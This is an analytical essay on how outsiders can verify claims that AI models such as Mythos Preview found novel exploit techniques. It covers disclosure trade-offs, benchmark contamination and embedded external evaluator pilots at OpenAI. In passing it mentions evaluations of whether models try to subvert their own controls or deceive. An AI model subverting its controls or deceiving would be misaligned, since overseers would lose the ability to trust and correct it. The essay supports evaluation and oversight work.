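| Stated basis for comparison | OpenAI's own knowledge | Lee's knowledge of public exploits and a private discussion | The range's design and the behaviour of earlier models |
| Tools the model had | A harness of specialised agents and virtual machines for testing | Source code, the patch and debugging tools | Kali Linux, with no internet access |
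| What outsiders can check | Flaws and fixes as they become public | The test environments and grader, but not Mythos Preview's transcripts | AISI's published counts, times and costs |

Lee makes the most specific claim, and his comparison with earlier exploits for the same flaw is the closest example in the table to a search for prior art. But someone could have published the same technique for a different flaw. Neither Lee nor AISI developed the model, but AISI is the most independent of the three judges because it also ran its own test. Its claim is the weakest evidence of novelty outside the test, because a route the designer didn't plan can still consist of textbook steps.

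OpenAI's claim is the broadest and has the least specific basis. The qualifier "to the best of our knowledge" is honest, but it doesn't specify which papers, talks or code anyone searched. People also easily drop it when they repeat the claim. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) refers simply to "previously unknown techniques", much as people retelling the story of the Erdős problems changed "listed as open" to "unsolved".

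### When proof would cause harm

To check these claims, an outsider would need to see how the exploits work, but an attacker would want the same information. OpenAI withholds product names, configurations and the workings of exploits from the system card because some affected systems may still be unpatched. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise leaves out the details of high-risk test tasks to prevent misuse.

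For single flaws, delaying publication resolves much of the conflict. A finder tells the maintainers in private, waits for a fix and then publishes. When Anthropic described the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, a patch already existed, and within weeks other researchers were testing whether older models could find it too. Because the details were public, they could argue about how much help those models had needed.

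Techniques fit this schedule less well because they can remain useful after any one flaw is patched. A developer can therefore have a good reason to withhold a technique long after publishing the flaws. That reason applies equally to an old technique that nobody recognised, so a refusal to publish isn't evidence of whether the technique is new.

Secrecy also helps keep models from learning the answers to tests. ExploitBench is public, so outsiders can rerun its grader, but models could learn its answers. OpenAI distrusts its own perfect score on it partly for that reason, and relies on newer flaws in a private version that outsiders can't inspect. The public result is therefore easier to check but weaker evidence of novelty. AISI's unpublished tasks involve the same trade-off.

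Evaluators can disclose whether the model worked offline, how many attempts it had and who judged the result without revealing how to attack a system. The evaluators behind all three claims have published at least some of this. But readers can't search for prior art without knowing the technique itself, because a category such as "makes an exploit more reliable" is far too broad.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

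Someone outside the company could read the details in confidence and publish only their conclusion. Until recently, outside testers had little opportunity to do this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that these testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. A tester with only the final version can measure what the model does but learns little about what it was trained on.

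In 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with the same level of access as employees, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same pledge on 12 September.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The rules also cover conflicts of interest and how to resolve disputes.

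NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's commitment.

For claims of novelty, what assessors examine matters more than how long they stay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither organisation has said it will compare exploit techniques with prior art or search the training data for them. Employee-level access might make such work possible, but specialists in the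 relevant software would still need to examine the evidence.

If they did, the right to redact would matter a great deal, because companies would want the workings of an exploit removed early on, usually with good reason. An assessor could still report that a technique had a precedent without describing either. Irregular already publishes this kind of finding on zero-days, giving the type of product and the general effect but not the details.

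OpenAI has agreed to one of Apollo's terms, "meta-transparency", which lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. If the same term applied to a review of exploit techniques, readers could tell whether an assessor had searched thoroughly and found no precedent or had never received the material needed to search.
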